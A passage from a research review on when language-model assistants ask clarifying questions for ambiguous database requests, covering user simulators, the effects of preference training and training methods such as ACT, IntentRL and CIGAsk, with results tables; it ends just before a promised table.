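Huo and colleagues had human experts play the user for seven models on 100 tasks, then compared each model's success rate with its rate when a simulator played the user. The correlation was 0.84 with the two-stage simulator and 0.61 with an ordinary one, both running on GPT-4o. With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.84 correlation runs from about 0.24 to 0.98, which is too wide to show how much better the two-stage simulator is. Experts may also find technical questions easier to answer than ordinary users would.

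Larger studies in other fields have had mixed results. *SWE-Together* (2026) showed annotators pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user. The annotators picked the simulated user as the real one in 46% of 312 judgments, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a simulated user can sound like a person and still behave differently over a whole task. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated users in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, with 451 people. On an index of how closely simulated users match real ones, the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, while humans scored 92.7. The test's automatic pass-or-fail score, which checks the final state of a database, was also largely unrelated to how people rated the agents. A good execution-match score may likewise be a poor guide to whether the conversation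 was tolerable.

The study by Pranav M R and colleagues is more directly about clarifying questions, but it tested image generation. Each of 76 participants saw a photograph and wrote a request for an image that would match it. An assistant asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop at any time. The software then generated the image. Over 456 rounds, the researchers compared an open model, Qwen3-8B, with a version they had trained on conversations with simulated users.

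| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity between image and photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model produced better matches and took less of people's time, so practice with simulated users carried over to real ones. But its advantage was smaller with people (0.014–0.034 across several measures of similarity) than with simulated users (0.040–0.195). The comparison isn't exact, because people wrote their own requests while the simulated users' requests had details deliberately removed.

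The simulations also failed to predict that people would answer fewer questions from the better assistant. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop when they feel they have communicated enough, whereas their simulated users stopped at random. A more realistic simulator could make the chance of stopping depend on how much important information is still missing.

The participants could also look at the photograph whenever the assistant asked about it, and its details never changed. Many database users, such as a shop manager with no view on how to weight an average, have nothing similar to look at.

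## Does preference training discourage clarifying questions?

Models often guess silently even when they can compute both readings of a question, and agents that are free to ask tend to stop too soon. A common explanation is that preference training discourages questions, because raters may prefer a finished answer. This is plausible, and in at least one widely used dataset the preferred replies do contain fewer questions. But experiments that compare models before and after preference training give mixed results, and few measure the kind of asking that matters for databases.

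### Raters who see only one reply

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that leading models may rarely ask such questions because of how their replies are rated in training. Raters usually read a conversation and rank several candidates for the assistant's next reply. A direct answer is already complete when they rank it, but a clarifying question helps only after the user has replied and the assistant has answered. Raters may therefore prefer an answer that assumes one meaning of the request to a question whose benefit they can't yet see.

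Herlihy, Neville and colleagues had made the same argument in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) by comparing two objectives. Preference training aims to maximise the average usefulness of a single reply, given the request and what the user wants. A user would rather have a model that maximises the usefulness of the whole conversation. Herlihy and colleagues add that the rater usually did not write the request and may not know what the user wants. That makes the problem worse for databases, since a rater who sees "$2.00" cannot tell that the user wanted $1.50.

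Suppose 60% of the people who ask for the average rental price per day want the average of the daily prices, and 40% want the average price divided by the average duration. The assistant can guess the more popular reading, which we assume it always computes correctly, or it can ask which one the user wants.

| What the rater judges | Guessing | Asking | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first reply | Right figure for 60% | No figure yet | Guessing |
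| The outcome, if 90% of answers after the user's reply are correct | Right figure for 60% | Right figure for 90% | Asking |
| The outcome, if 50% of answers after the user's reply are correct | Right figure for 60% | Right figure for 50% | Guessing |

The last row is realistic for a weak model. After Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr on 250 conversations, the queries it wrote after asking a clarifying question were correct only 50.7% of the time. Training such a model to guess would be reasonable until its SQL improved, so a low asking rate is not always evidence of biased ratings.

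Even when raters see the outcome, the guess can win if the developer reduces their ratings to a majority vote. In the 90% case, the 60% of users who wanted the popular reading get their figure sooner from the guess, so they may well vote for it. Nine tenths of the rest, or 36% of all users, get the right figure only if the assistant asks. If each group votes for the reply that serves it better, the guess wins by 60 to 36, although asking would satisfy 90% of users and guessing only 60%. Zhang, Knox and Choi avoid this in their training method by averaging accuracy over all the simulated users before comparing the two replies.

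Single-reply rating should discourage asking but not showing alternatives, because a reply that gives and explains both figures is complete when the rater sees it and contains the right figure for everyone. Herlihy and colleagues similarly predict that RLHF encourages direct answers and long replies that cover several possibilities. Single-reply rating therefore cannot explain on its own why the models in Xu and colleagues' experiment so often guessed silently, returning one count of attendees when they could compute two. Raters would also have to dislike the extra length or fail to notice that the second figure was missing.

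### What raters and reward models favour

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest count of questions in preference data, taken from UltraFeedback, a dataset of ranked replies that developers use for preference training. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. If the two groups are the same size, about 43% of the replies containing a question were preferred. This is a modest bias against questions, but training applies it over many thousands of comparisons.

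The count has two weaknesses as evidence for the rating argument. It covers every kind of question, including offers such as "Would you like to know more?", so we can learn little from it about clarifying questions in particular. And a language model produced UltraFeedback's rankings, so they don't show what human raters prefer.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined how a language model acting as a judge scored responses to requests that left out something important. They used GPT-4o to separate responses that asked for clarification from those that answered several interpretations. The judge gave the clarifying responses an average of 6.94 out of 10 and the responses with several answers 8.48. The single-reply argument predicts this result, including the advantage for showing alternatives. However, the researchers did not write matched pairs of replies to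 each request, so some of the gap may reflect other differences in the quality of the responses.

They found the same tendency in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model to score replies to real users' requests. Among the 50 requests most likely to divide human raters, eight were underspecified. In six of those, at least one model asked for clarification, and the response that asked lost in five of the six. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that developers who tune a model to score well on such a benchmark have a reason to stop it from asking clarifying questions.

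Reward models have a related problem, because the people whose rankings they predict during RLHF often disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several people had rated each pair of replies. Raters disagreed about which reply was better on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, and they held strong opposite preferences on 11% and 15%, respectively. Underspecified requests contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements. For example, one user asked the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One reply described the server's strengths, and the other was a command prompt awaiting input.

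A standard reward model gives each reply a single score. The difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers the first reply:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

If 60% of raters prefer the $2.00 answer to the $1.50 answer, the ideal difference between the two reward scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But developers commonly replace the individual votes with the majority choice, so the training data no longer shows that 40% of raters preferred $1.50. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models gave score differences as large for pairs that divided people as for pairs on which people agreed, even when training used every vote. Using the score difference to identify the divisive pairs worked slightly worse than chance. Training a model against such a reward does little to make it treat the film question differently from a clear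 one.

These tests compare pairs of answers, so they don't show whether a reward model would prefer an answer or a clarifying question for the same ambiguous request. Zhang, Knox and Choi come closer. They used a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-reply preferences to rank six clarifying questions for each request, then trained three small models towards the higher-ranked questions and measured how well the final answers matched what simulated users wanted. The score rose from 25.9 to 28.3 for Llama 2 and from 28.8 to 29.5 for Gemma, but fell from 31.5 to 30.9 for Llama 3. Ranking the questions by their outcome instead gave larger gains for all three. Single-reply preferences therefore seem to be a poor guide to which question is useful, but the experiment didn't test whether the reward model would have preferred no question at all.

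A researcher could test that easily by having a reward model score three replies to each of SpecBridge's ambiguous requests: a silent guess, a clarifying question, and a reply with both figures. The model would then score the same three replies to the matching clear request. A sound reward model should give the question a lower score when the request is clear, while one biased against questions would rank it last for both requests.

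### Asking before and after preference training

Shaikh and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a direct test of preference training. They used 100 online conversations in which one person gave another emotional support, and cut each to 22 messages. For every message from the helper, they gave a language model the real conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled whether each generated message asked a clarifying question to check the meaning of something already said, asked a follow-up question to learn more, or acknowledged what the other person had said.

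They started with Mistral 7B, an open model with no training as an assistant. They fine-tuned it on UltraChat, a collection of example conversations, and saved ten versions, or checkpoints, along the way. They then trained the best one with DPO on UltraFeedback and saved ten more. At each checkpoint, they used Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, to measure how well the model agreed with the human helper about which messages should clarify. On their scale, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

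Agreement showed no trend during supervised fine-tuning but fell during DPO, where its correlation with training steps was −0.78 for clarifying questions, −0.70 for follow-ups and −0.89 for acknowledgements. This decline concerns when the model asked rather than how often, and the rate of clarifying questions rose.

They also tested the Archangel models, which other researchers had trained from Llama 7B on three sets of human feedback, using either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF.

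| Source of the messages | Messages with a clarifying question | Agreement with human timing |
|---|---|---|
| Human helpers | 3.05% | 48.45 (between two people) |
| Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.47% | 12.39 |
| Mistral 7B, then DPO | 0.93% | 9.79 |
| Llama 7B, no assistant training | 3.01% | 14.47 |
| Llama 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 2.24% | 14.44 |
| Llama 7B, then DPO | 2.11% | 5.19 |
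| Llama 7B, then PPO | 2.58% | 6.52 |

The Mistral model asked about twice as often after DPO, but both rates are very low. If the helper wrote half of the 2,200 messages, it asked about five clarifying questions before DPO and ten after. The confidence intervals overlap for both the rate and the agreement, so neither difference between the two rows is reliable. The correlation over ten checkpoints is better evidence that timing got worse, but successive checkpoints of a single run resemble one another, so the trend is less certain than it looks.

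The Archangel results are more useful because the feedback came from people. Shaikh and colleagues report that the rate of all three kinds of message fell by an average of 7.0% after PPO and 12.1% after DPO, but the rate of clarifying questions rose by about 15% after PPO and fell by about 6% after DPO. The largest fall in clarifying questions, about 26%, came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. But agreement with human timing held steady during supervised fine-tuning and then dropped by more than half with either algorithm.

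Taken at face value, the experiments suggest that preference training made clarifying questions less well timed, but they give little sign that it made them rarer. It's uncertain how much of this applies to databases. An emotional-support conversation has no reference result, and a model can ask a clarifying question at a sensible point where the human helper didn't. Clarifying questions were also so scarce that the figure for agreement between two people rests on only four of them. GPT-4's labels for clarifying questions were imperfect, and only five examples from these conversations were available to check them.

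### Preference-trained models that learn to ask

An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests the opposite. Their training method, ACT, contrasts asking with answering, and they usually applied it to Zephyr. Zephyr is Mistral 7B after instruction tuning on UltraChat and DPO on UltraFeedback, a recipe Shaikh and colleagues had copied for their Mistral run. As a check, Chen and colleagues also applied ACT to plain Mistral 7B, training both models on 50 conversations about financial tables and reports.

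| Starting model | Training on the 50 conversations | Choosing to ask or answer | Answers after clarifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 57.7 | 27.7 |
| Zephyr | Supervised fine-tuning | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| Mistral 7B | ACT | 75.7 | 31.9 |
| Zephyr | ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 |

(Both scores run from 0 to 100. The one for choosing gives equal weight to cases that need a question and cases that don't.)

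Zephyr did better on both measures with either kind of training. If preference training had lastingly damaged a model's ability to decide when to ask, the untuned model should have done better. But Zephyr had also had instruction tuning, which teaches a model to hold a conversation, and that may account for the whole difference. The experiment lacks a third starting point, a Mistral model with the instruction tuning but without DPO. It also measures how well each model learns to ask from examples, not how readily it asks before that training.

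Results from prompting suggest that a model can lose the habit of asking clarifying questions without losing the ability. Su and Cardie tested ten models on AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and found that each asked for clarification on at most about 5% of the ambiguous ones. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) used the same set but gave a model a list of permitted actions that included asking and giving several answers. That model overused both. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but a model with a deeply ingrained tendency not to ask would be unlikely to ask too often just because a prompt offered the option. Herlihy and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4 mostly answered directly when a request left out something essential, but that a simple prompt shifted it towards asking.

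Finished models also differ widely in how often they ask clarifying questions, as Ta and colleagues' results show. If preference training always suppressed questions, other parts of training would have to be able to outweigh its effect.

Jung, Mun and colleagues, in *How Do LLMs Ask Questions?* (2025), compared newer models at several stages of training. They gave each version posts from a Reddit forum for everyday questions and sorted any questions in the replies by purpose. For OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, the base model, which had only learned to continue text, produced more requests for information than the later versions, whereas for Llama 4 the tuned version produced more than the base model. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the model or on how its developer trained it.

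OLMo 2's base model also asked more questions than the version with only supervised fine-tuning, so at least part of the decline happened before preference training, as in the Archangel results. But a base model given a Reddit post may simply continue it with a typical Reddit comment, which often contains questions. The decline might show only that the model stopped imitating a forum. Many of the tuned models' questions were also closing offers to explain a related topic, which wouldn't help someone whose database question has two meanings.

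### Other reasons a model might guess

A model trained to imitate example responses will rarely ask clarifying questions if the examples rarely do. Shaikh and colleagues found that the assistant asked a question of any kind in only 11.83% of UltraChat samples, and clarifying questions are a fraction of those. The text-to-SQL datasets Spider and BIRD pair every question with a query, even the ambiguous ones, so a model trained on those pairs gets no examples of asking. It can therefore learn to guess even if no rater prefers guesses.

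Training on better examples can quickly reverse this. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on a shopping task in which the user refers to an item such as "that jacket" and several items may match. The training examples came from a program that knew the intended item and asked only the questions needed to identify it. After this training, the model asked questions about every ambiguous request in the test and none of the clear ones. This was easier than it would be with a database, because the model saw a list of the matching items, which had only one entry when the request was clear.

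Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. *Abstain-R1* (2026) studies questions that cannot be answered as posed. In its tests, a few worked examples raised Qwen2.5 7B's clarification score from 2.3 to 36.7, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 62.4% to 58.8%. A model that starts clarifying after only a few examples probably had much of the skill already, but nothing had prompted it to use that skill.

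Rewards that depend on a single reference answer are another possible cause. If training ends at the first reply, a clarifying question earns nothing, and neither does returning both figures if the scoring program accepts only one result. In the 60/40 case, guessing the popular reading earns an average reward of 0.6 if the reference follows that reading 60% of the time. Human raters might at least see the value of a question or a second figure, so these rewards discourage both more strongly than single-reply rating does and better explain silent guessing.

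*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) starts from this kind of reward. The standard reward in its setting measures word overlap between the final answer and one reference answer. The paper adds a bonus for asking when a request is ambiguous and a separate reward for how much the user's reply raises the probability of the reference answer. These additions would be needed only if the standard reward gave too little credit for useful questions.

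Reinforcement learning can reduce asking even when the simulated user replies and asking increases the expected reward. Khebour and Krishnaswamy continued training their model without using human preferences. The reward was 1 for the right item or −1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each question. When two items remain, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking a question that separates them earns 0.9. Yet in one of five runs with a common algorithm called GRPO, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. GRPO gives every step in a conversation the same credit, so a useful question gets no more credit than a redundant one in the same conversation.

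Small changes to a reward can instead encourage a model to hold back from answering. The model in *Abstain-R1* became far too cautious when training did not penalise it for declining answerable questions, and adding a penalty restored much of its accuracy. *When and What to Ask* (2026) penalises answering too early (−2.0) more than even a question that misses every needed detail (−0.8).

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) addresses the opposite risk, that a fixed penalty for irrelevant questions would favour models that assume. Its penalty starts small and grows as the user reveals more. For example, three unresolved two-way choices give eight combinations, so the score divides the penalty by eight. The divisor halves each time the user settles a choice, until an irrelevant question receives the full penalty.

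Many recent models have been through all three kinds of training, so testing finished models cannot show which kind made them guess. Su and Cardie attribute the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it to rewards for answers that raters find helpful, but they tested only finished models. They also found that models asked even less when given relevant passages with the questions. A database assistant always has the schema, which may likewise make a request look ready to answer.

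### A test with successive checkpoints

A researcher could separate these causes by giving the same ambiguous and clear database questions to every checkpoint from one model's training. SpecBridge's groups of three matched requests would suit this test.

1. Take checkpoints from the end of supervised fine-tuning, from several points during preference training, and from any later training with checkable rewards.
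2. Give each checkpoint all three requests in a group, in separate conversations. Use one prompt that doesn't mention clarification and another that permits it.
3. Record whether the reply asks about the choice, mentions it, returns both results or guesses silently. Ignore closing offers and questions about anything else.
4. Check the SQL for the clear requests, so that a change in the model's ability to compute a reading does not look like a change in its willingness to ask.
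5. Train a second copy for the same number of steps on the preferred replies alone, without the comparisons. If its asking changes just as much, the content of the replies is responsible, not the act of ranking them.

Training a third copy on rankings of whole conversations would test the single-reply argument. Both copies would start from the same model and receive the same requests, so if the third copy kept asking clarifying questions while the copy trained on single replies stopped, the likely cause would be the timing of the rating.

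The clear requests are essential for interpreting a change in the asking rate. The model may have become less willing to ask, or worse at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that each request produces some internal evidence of ambiguity and that the model asks when this evidence passes a threshold. The standard version also assumes that the evidence is normally distributed for both kinds of request, with the same spread but a higher mean for ambiguous ones.

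Let *H* be the asking rate on ambiguous requests and *F* the asking rate on clear ones. The function *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0. The distance between the two distributions, in standard deviations, is

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

and the threshold, measured from the midpoint between them, is −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2. A higher threshold means less willingness to ask.

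Suppose a model asks about 60% of ambiguous requests and 20% of clear ones before preference training, and 30% and 5% afterwards. Before training, d′ is 0.253 − (−0.842), or about 1.10. Afterwards it is −0.524 − (−1.645), or about 1.12.

| Checkpoint | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Afterwards, if only willingness falls | 30% | 5% | 1.12 | 1.08 |
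| Afterwards, if discrimination falls too | 30% | 20% | 0.32 | 0.68 |

In the middle row, the model asks about ambiguous requests half as often but distinguishes them from clear ones as well as before. Simpler comparisons of the two asking rates are misleading here, because the gap shrinks from 40 points to 25, suggesting the model has become less discriminating, while the ratio doubles from three to six, suggesting the opposite. In the last row, the model still asks about 30% of ambiguous requests but has lost much of its ability to distinguish them from clear ones. A test containing only ambiguous requests could not tell these two rows apart.

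Real models can do worse than any of these. Before training, Khebour and Krishnaswamy's Qwen model asked something on 51.9% of the clear requests and only 26.1% of the ambiguous ones, which gives a d′ of about −0.69. Most of its questions were offers to add an item to the cart or to help with something else, so counting question marks would overstate how often it tried to clarify a request.

Being less willing to ask is not necessarily a fault either. The earlier penalties were 10 for an unnoticed wrong answer and 2 for a question. If guesses are wrong for 40% of ambiguous requests, and one request in five is ambiguous, the average loss per request is 0.88 before preference training and 0.76 in the middle row of the table. The less willing model does better because it asks fewer questions about clear requests. If half the requests are ambiguous, the losses are 1.60 and 1.75, and the earlier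 model does better. The two models break even when one request in three is ambiguous. A shift in the threshold could therefore be a sensible adjustment to the requests that raters usually see, and still be wrong for a database where many more questions are ambiguous.

SpecBridge is large enough to detect a big change in discrimination but not a small one. With 204 ambiguous requests and 408 clear ones, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the first two d′ values in the table would be about 0.35, if every reply were independent. That is small enough to detect the fall from 1.10 to 0.32, but a fall to 0.90 could easily go unnoticed. With open models, researchers could get more information from each request by measuring the probability of a clarifying question instead of recording one reply. They could also vary the threshold on that probability to check the assumption of equal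 widths, which they cannot check from two asking rates alone.

No published study appears to have run this test on database questions. Shaikh and colleagues' Mistral experiment comes closest, since it followed one model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. However, it had no matched clear and ambiguous requests, and very few clarifying questions to count. Jung and colleagues compared stages of newer models but did not use ambiguous tasks. A better test could use the matched requests in SpecBridge and OLMo 2, which is available at several stages of its training.

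## Training models to ask or to show the alternatives

To stop a model from guessing silently, developers have to change what its training rewards. According to *Reward Blindness* (2026), text-to-SQL models such as Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 and SQL-R1 are trained with a reward that checks only for a match with a single reference result, which favours guessing. Researchers have tried several other rewards, but most of them would favour asking or listing alternatives every time if the training included no clear questions.

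### Ranking questions by the answers they lead to

Raters who see a single reply may undervalue a clarifying question, so Zhang, Knox and Choi rank it only after the user has replied and the model has answered. They call these rankings double-turn preferences. The method requires requests that people have answered in several different ways, because each answer can represent a user who meant something different.

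1. The model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. A simulated user replies to each question, once for every answer that people gave.
3. A separately trained model answers each of these users. The question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. The direct answer's score is the share of users whose answer it matches.
4. In each pair of candidates, the one with the higher score wins. If a question ties with the direct answer, the direct answer wins.
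5. DPO trains the model towards the winners.

Suppose one user wants the average of the daily prices and another wants the average price divided by the average duration. Answering "$2.00" scores 1/2 because it is right for only one of them. Asking whether longer rentals should count for more scores 1, if the SQL that follows is correct. Asking whether the user wants dollars scores 1/2 because both users still get the same figure, and the direct answer wins the tie. If the request had already specified the average of the daily prices, the direct answer and the question about longer rentals would both score 1, and the direct answer would again win.

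Zhang, Knox and Choi tested the method on general-knowledge questions, not databases. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of wanted answers that the model gave with the share of its answers that were wanted. Models that always asked scored 32.8 with Llama 2, 36.5 with Llama 3 and 33.9 with Gemma. These scores were 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than those of the same models trained on single-reply rankings.

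The models were less successful at deciding when to ask. Versions that could either ask or answer asked for clarification on about 56–61% of the questions and scored only 24.3, 29.1 and 24.6. Models that always asked did better, even without preference training. Zhang, Knox and Choi report that their method decided whether to ask 3% more accurately than existing methods. They counted a direct answer as the right choice only if the question was clear and the answer was correct. With Llama 2, their model chose correctly 61.9% of the time, compared with 57.7% and 60.1% for two rival methods and 55.4% for random choice.

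The same model's decisions about when to ask matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choice. Always asking would have scored 59.8%, because 1,172 of the 1,960 test questions are ambiguous. The labels are an imperfect standard, since asking about an ambiguity doesn't help if the model would still answer wrongly after the reply. Even so, the model learned what to ask much better than when to ask.

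The tie rule was also weak at preventing needless questions. On questions with only one accepted answer, double-turn training raised the F1 of the always-asking Llama 2 from 31.0 to 38.3. The simulated user knows the answer, and its reply can hint at the answer without stating it. A needless question then scores higher than a direct answer, so the tie rule does not apply.

### Practising the rest of the conversation

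Chen and colleagues built ACT for cases where a developer has only a few conversations to train on. Each conversation needs the correct final answer and a label for whether the assistant should ask or answer next.

1. The labelled reply starts as the winner. A large model, Gemini Ultra, writes a reply that does the opposite, and this starts as the loser.
2. The model in training writes its own reply.
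3. If it asks when it should answer, or answers when it should ask, its reply becomes the new loser.
4. If it makes the right choice, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. A correct answer makes the whole exchange the new winner, and a wrong one makes it the new loser.
5. DPO updates the model, and the process repeats with other conversations.

For a winner *w* and a loser *l*, the DPO loss is

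−log σ( β log[π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)] − β log[π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)] ),

where π is the probability that the model now gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). The loss falls as the winner gains probability relative to the loser. The constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to those changes.

Step 4 takes into account how the model uses the reply. If the model asks the right question about rental prices but then writes a faulty query, the exchange counts as a loss. In a test on financial tables with 50 training conversations, the full method scored 57.2 on answers given after a clarifying question. The score fell to 50.1 without the simulated continuation, and to 40.5 without both the continuation and the model's own replies.

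The AmbigSQL results compare ACT with supervised fine-tuning on the same conversations. All the rows are for the Zephyr model, and half of the test questions are ambiguous.

| Training conversations | Method | Right choice to ask or answer | Correct final query | Correct query after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Supervised fine-tuning | 77.4% | 21.9% | 13.9% |
| 50 | ACT | 80.8% | 43.6% | 38.1% |
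| 100 | Supervised fine-tuning | 97.2% | 43.3% | 34.3% |
| 100 | ACT | 99.2% | 48.0% | 49.6% |
| 250 | Supervised fine-tuning | 99.8% | 51.0% | 50.7% |
| 250 | ACT | 99.9% | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| 14,000 | Supervised fine-tuning | 99.8% | 63.1% | 60.4% |

When trained on 100 conversations, ACT almost always chose correctly between asking and answering, but fewer than half of its final queries were correct. It beat fine-tuning by 15 points after the user's reply, but the overall figures imply that it was about six points behind on the clear questions. With 250 conversations, the two methods were nearly level. Chen and colleagues did not train ACT on all 14,000 examples, and they expect ordinary fine-tuning to catch up when data are plentiful. ACT's extra steps are therefore most useful to a developer with very few examples.

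### Ambiguity or missing words

Zephyr's choices between asking and answering became nearly perfect with either method as the number of training conversations rose from 50 to 100, so ACT's contrast between the two can't be the reason. Zephyr more likely learned to spot when words were missing from AmbigSQL's questions, as in "Which ones live in the state of Indiana".

ACT's results on Abg-CoQA support the suspicion that Zephyr had learned how Gemini shortens questions. In that dataset, people marked which questions about a passage were ambiguous, and no model had removed words from them. After training on 250 conversations, ACT chose correctly on 86.2% of the questions. Saparina and Lapata count 123 ambiguous questions among the 1,055 in the test set, so a model that never asked would be right about 88% of the time. The same model, trained by the same method on the same number of conversations,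 was nearly perfect on the database questions. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because passages differ from databases and people's labels are less consistent than a program's.

AmbigSQL also reveals little about the quality of the model's questions. The simulated user sees the target query and is told to reply with a rephrased request that reflects it, so even a question that missed the ambiguity completely would get a helpful reply. In one of the examples given to the simulator, the assistant asks whether the user wants a list of all the counties in the database, and the user replies that they want the county of one particular campus.

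### Rewarding every reading

Saparina and Lapata's IntentRL trains a model to show the alternative readings of a question instead of asking the user to clarify. Training requires only the reference answers for each question, not example clarifying questions or written descriptions of the readings.

1. The model thinks through what the question could mean, then writes up to five readings, each with its query.
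2. It does this 16 times for each training question.
3. A program runs the queries and pairs them with the reference results.
4. Each of the 16 responses gets a reward, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The algorithm, DAPO, is a variant of GRPO that skips questions on which every response did equally well.

If *m* of the model's *k* queries match the *n* reference results, the reward is recall (*m*/*n*) on ambiguous questions and precision (*m*/*k*) on clear ones.

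BIRD's question about schools in Riverside can be read in three ways, which give answers of 6, 7 and 60. A clear version would specify the city, and its answer would be 7.

| Request | Results returned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Schools in Riverside | 7 | 1/3 |
| | 7 and 60 | 2/3 |
| | 6, 7 and 60 | 1 |
| | 6, 7, 60 and two wrong figures | 1 |
| Schools in the city of Riverside | 7 | 1 |
| | 7 and 60 | 1/2 |
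| | 7 and four others | 1/5 |

Wrong figures cost nothing on the ambiguous request. Only the clear questions discourage the model from filling its list with them.

Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on AMBROSIA's training questions and tested it on 131 ambiguous questions and 309 clear ones. They gave the prompted models the same instructions to look for several readings.

| Model | Full coverage, ambiguous | Precision, ambiguous | Correct query included, clear | Precision, clear |
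|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 3.8% | 30.8% | 22.0% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, prompted | 18.3% | 48.9% | 74.1% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 16.0% | 45.7% | 82.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised fine-tuning | 58.8% | 75.6% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, IntentRL | 74.1% | 77.5% | 88.7% | 74.7% |

IntentRL's lead over supervised fine-tuning is 20 of the 131 ambiguous questions. IntentRL also led with Gemma 3 4B (69.5% to 50.4%) and Llama 3.1 8B (71.8% to 64.9%), so the gain does not depend on one starting model.

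The comparison with the larger prompted models is less fair, because they had no training on AMBROSIA, and some of what the small model learned from it has nothing to do with ambiguity. After training, the small model included a correct query for 88.7% of clear questions, up from 22.0% and above GPT-5.4, presumably because it had learned the dataset's conventions, such as which columns a reference query returns. But GPT-5.4 is only about 6 points behind on clear questions and 58 points behind on full coverage, so these conventions can't explain most of the coverage gap, and the small model had mainly learned to list the readings.

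The descriptions that accompany the queries are usually sound. Three people judged whether each description explained its query in 30 ambiguous examples, and 91.7% of their judgments were positive. In the failures, the model sometimes only rephrased the question, or described an interpretation correctly but wrote a query that didn't match it.

Listing the readings first also helps a model ask about them. Untrained Qwen3 4B covered all the readings for 8.4% of the ambiguous questions when it asked an open question and then answered every reply a simulated user might give. IntentRL covered them all for 63.4% when it listed the readings before doing the same. That is below the 74.1% it reached by just showing its list, because writing the question, simulating the replies and answering them can each introduce errors.

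A model can also give more readings without extra training. Xu and colleagues tested Decide-then-answer, a method that needs no training, on 150 new AMBROSIA questions per model. The share of ambiguous questions for which it returned every reading was 28.9 percentage points higher than with a single answer, with no measurable loss of precision. A rival method with no step for clear questions had a share 8.3 points higher than Decide-then-answer, but its precision was 19.2 points lower. An extra step before the SQL may be the only practical option for a company that uses a commercial model it can't retrain. A company with its own small model and a few thousand suitable questions could instead train the model to return all the readings in one call.

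### Comparing IntentRL with ACT

Saparina and Lapata also compared IntentRL with ACT on Abg-CoQA. On similarity in meaning to the reference answers, IntentRL scored 83.0 and ACT 75.1. Saparina and Lapata suggest that showing several answers at once can be more effective than asking, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of that choice because the methods differ in several other ways.

ACT's score comes from Zephyr, a 2023 model, while IntentRL started from the much newer Qwen3 4B. ACT's training set had 250 conversations, and IntentRL's had 6,468 questions. IntentRL could also offer several answers to a question, whereas ACT gave one after the user's reply.

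In later results, changing the starting model made about three times as much difference as changing the training method. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* applies one method, CIGAsk, to several models and tests them on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and reports. CIGAsk scored 70.9 with Zephyr as the starting model and 79.5 with Qwen2.5 7B. ACT's published score with Zephyr is 68.1. Even the 2.8-point gap between the methods may reflect CIGAsk's larger training set. A fair comparison of asking and showing would require training the same model on the same questions both ways.

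### Paying for the information in a reply

ACT credits or blames a whole exchange, so it can't show which question in a long conversation was useful. CIGAsk gives each question its own reward. A frozen copy of the model, which training never changes, estimates how likely the reference answer is with the user's reply and without it:

reward for a question = 0.3 × [ln P(answer, with the reply) − ln P(answer, without it)].

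If the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80%, the reward for the question is 0.3 × ln 4, or about 0.42. The reward is zero if the reply leaves that probability unchanged. The method limits the difference in the brackets to between −0.5 and 2 so that a single reply can't dominate the training.

This reward says nothing about conversations in which the model never asks. CIGAsk therefore adds a second reward at the end of the conversation, which depends on whether people labelled the request as ambiguous:

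| Request | Model asked | Model did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Retraining Qwen2.5 7B without one or both rewards shows what each reward contributes. The table adds d′, which measures how well a model's questions separate ambiguous requests from clear ones. Each row comes from a single training run.

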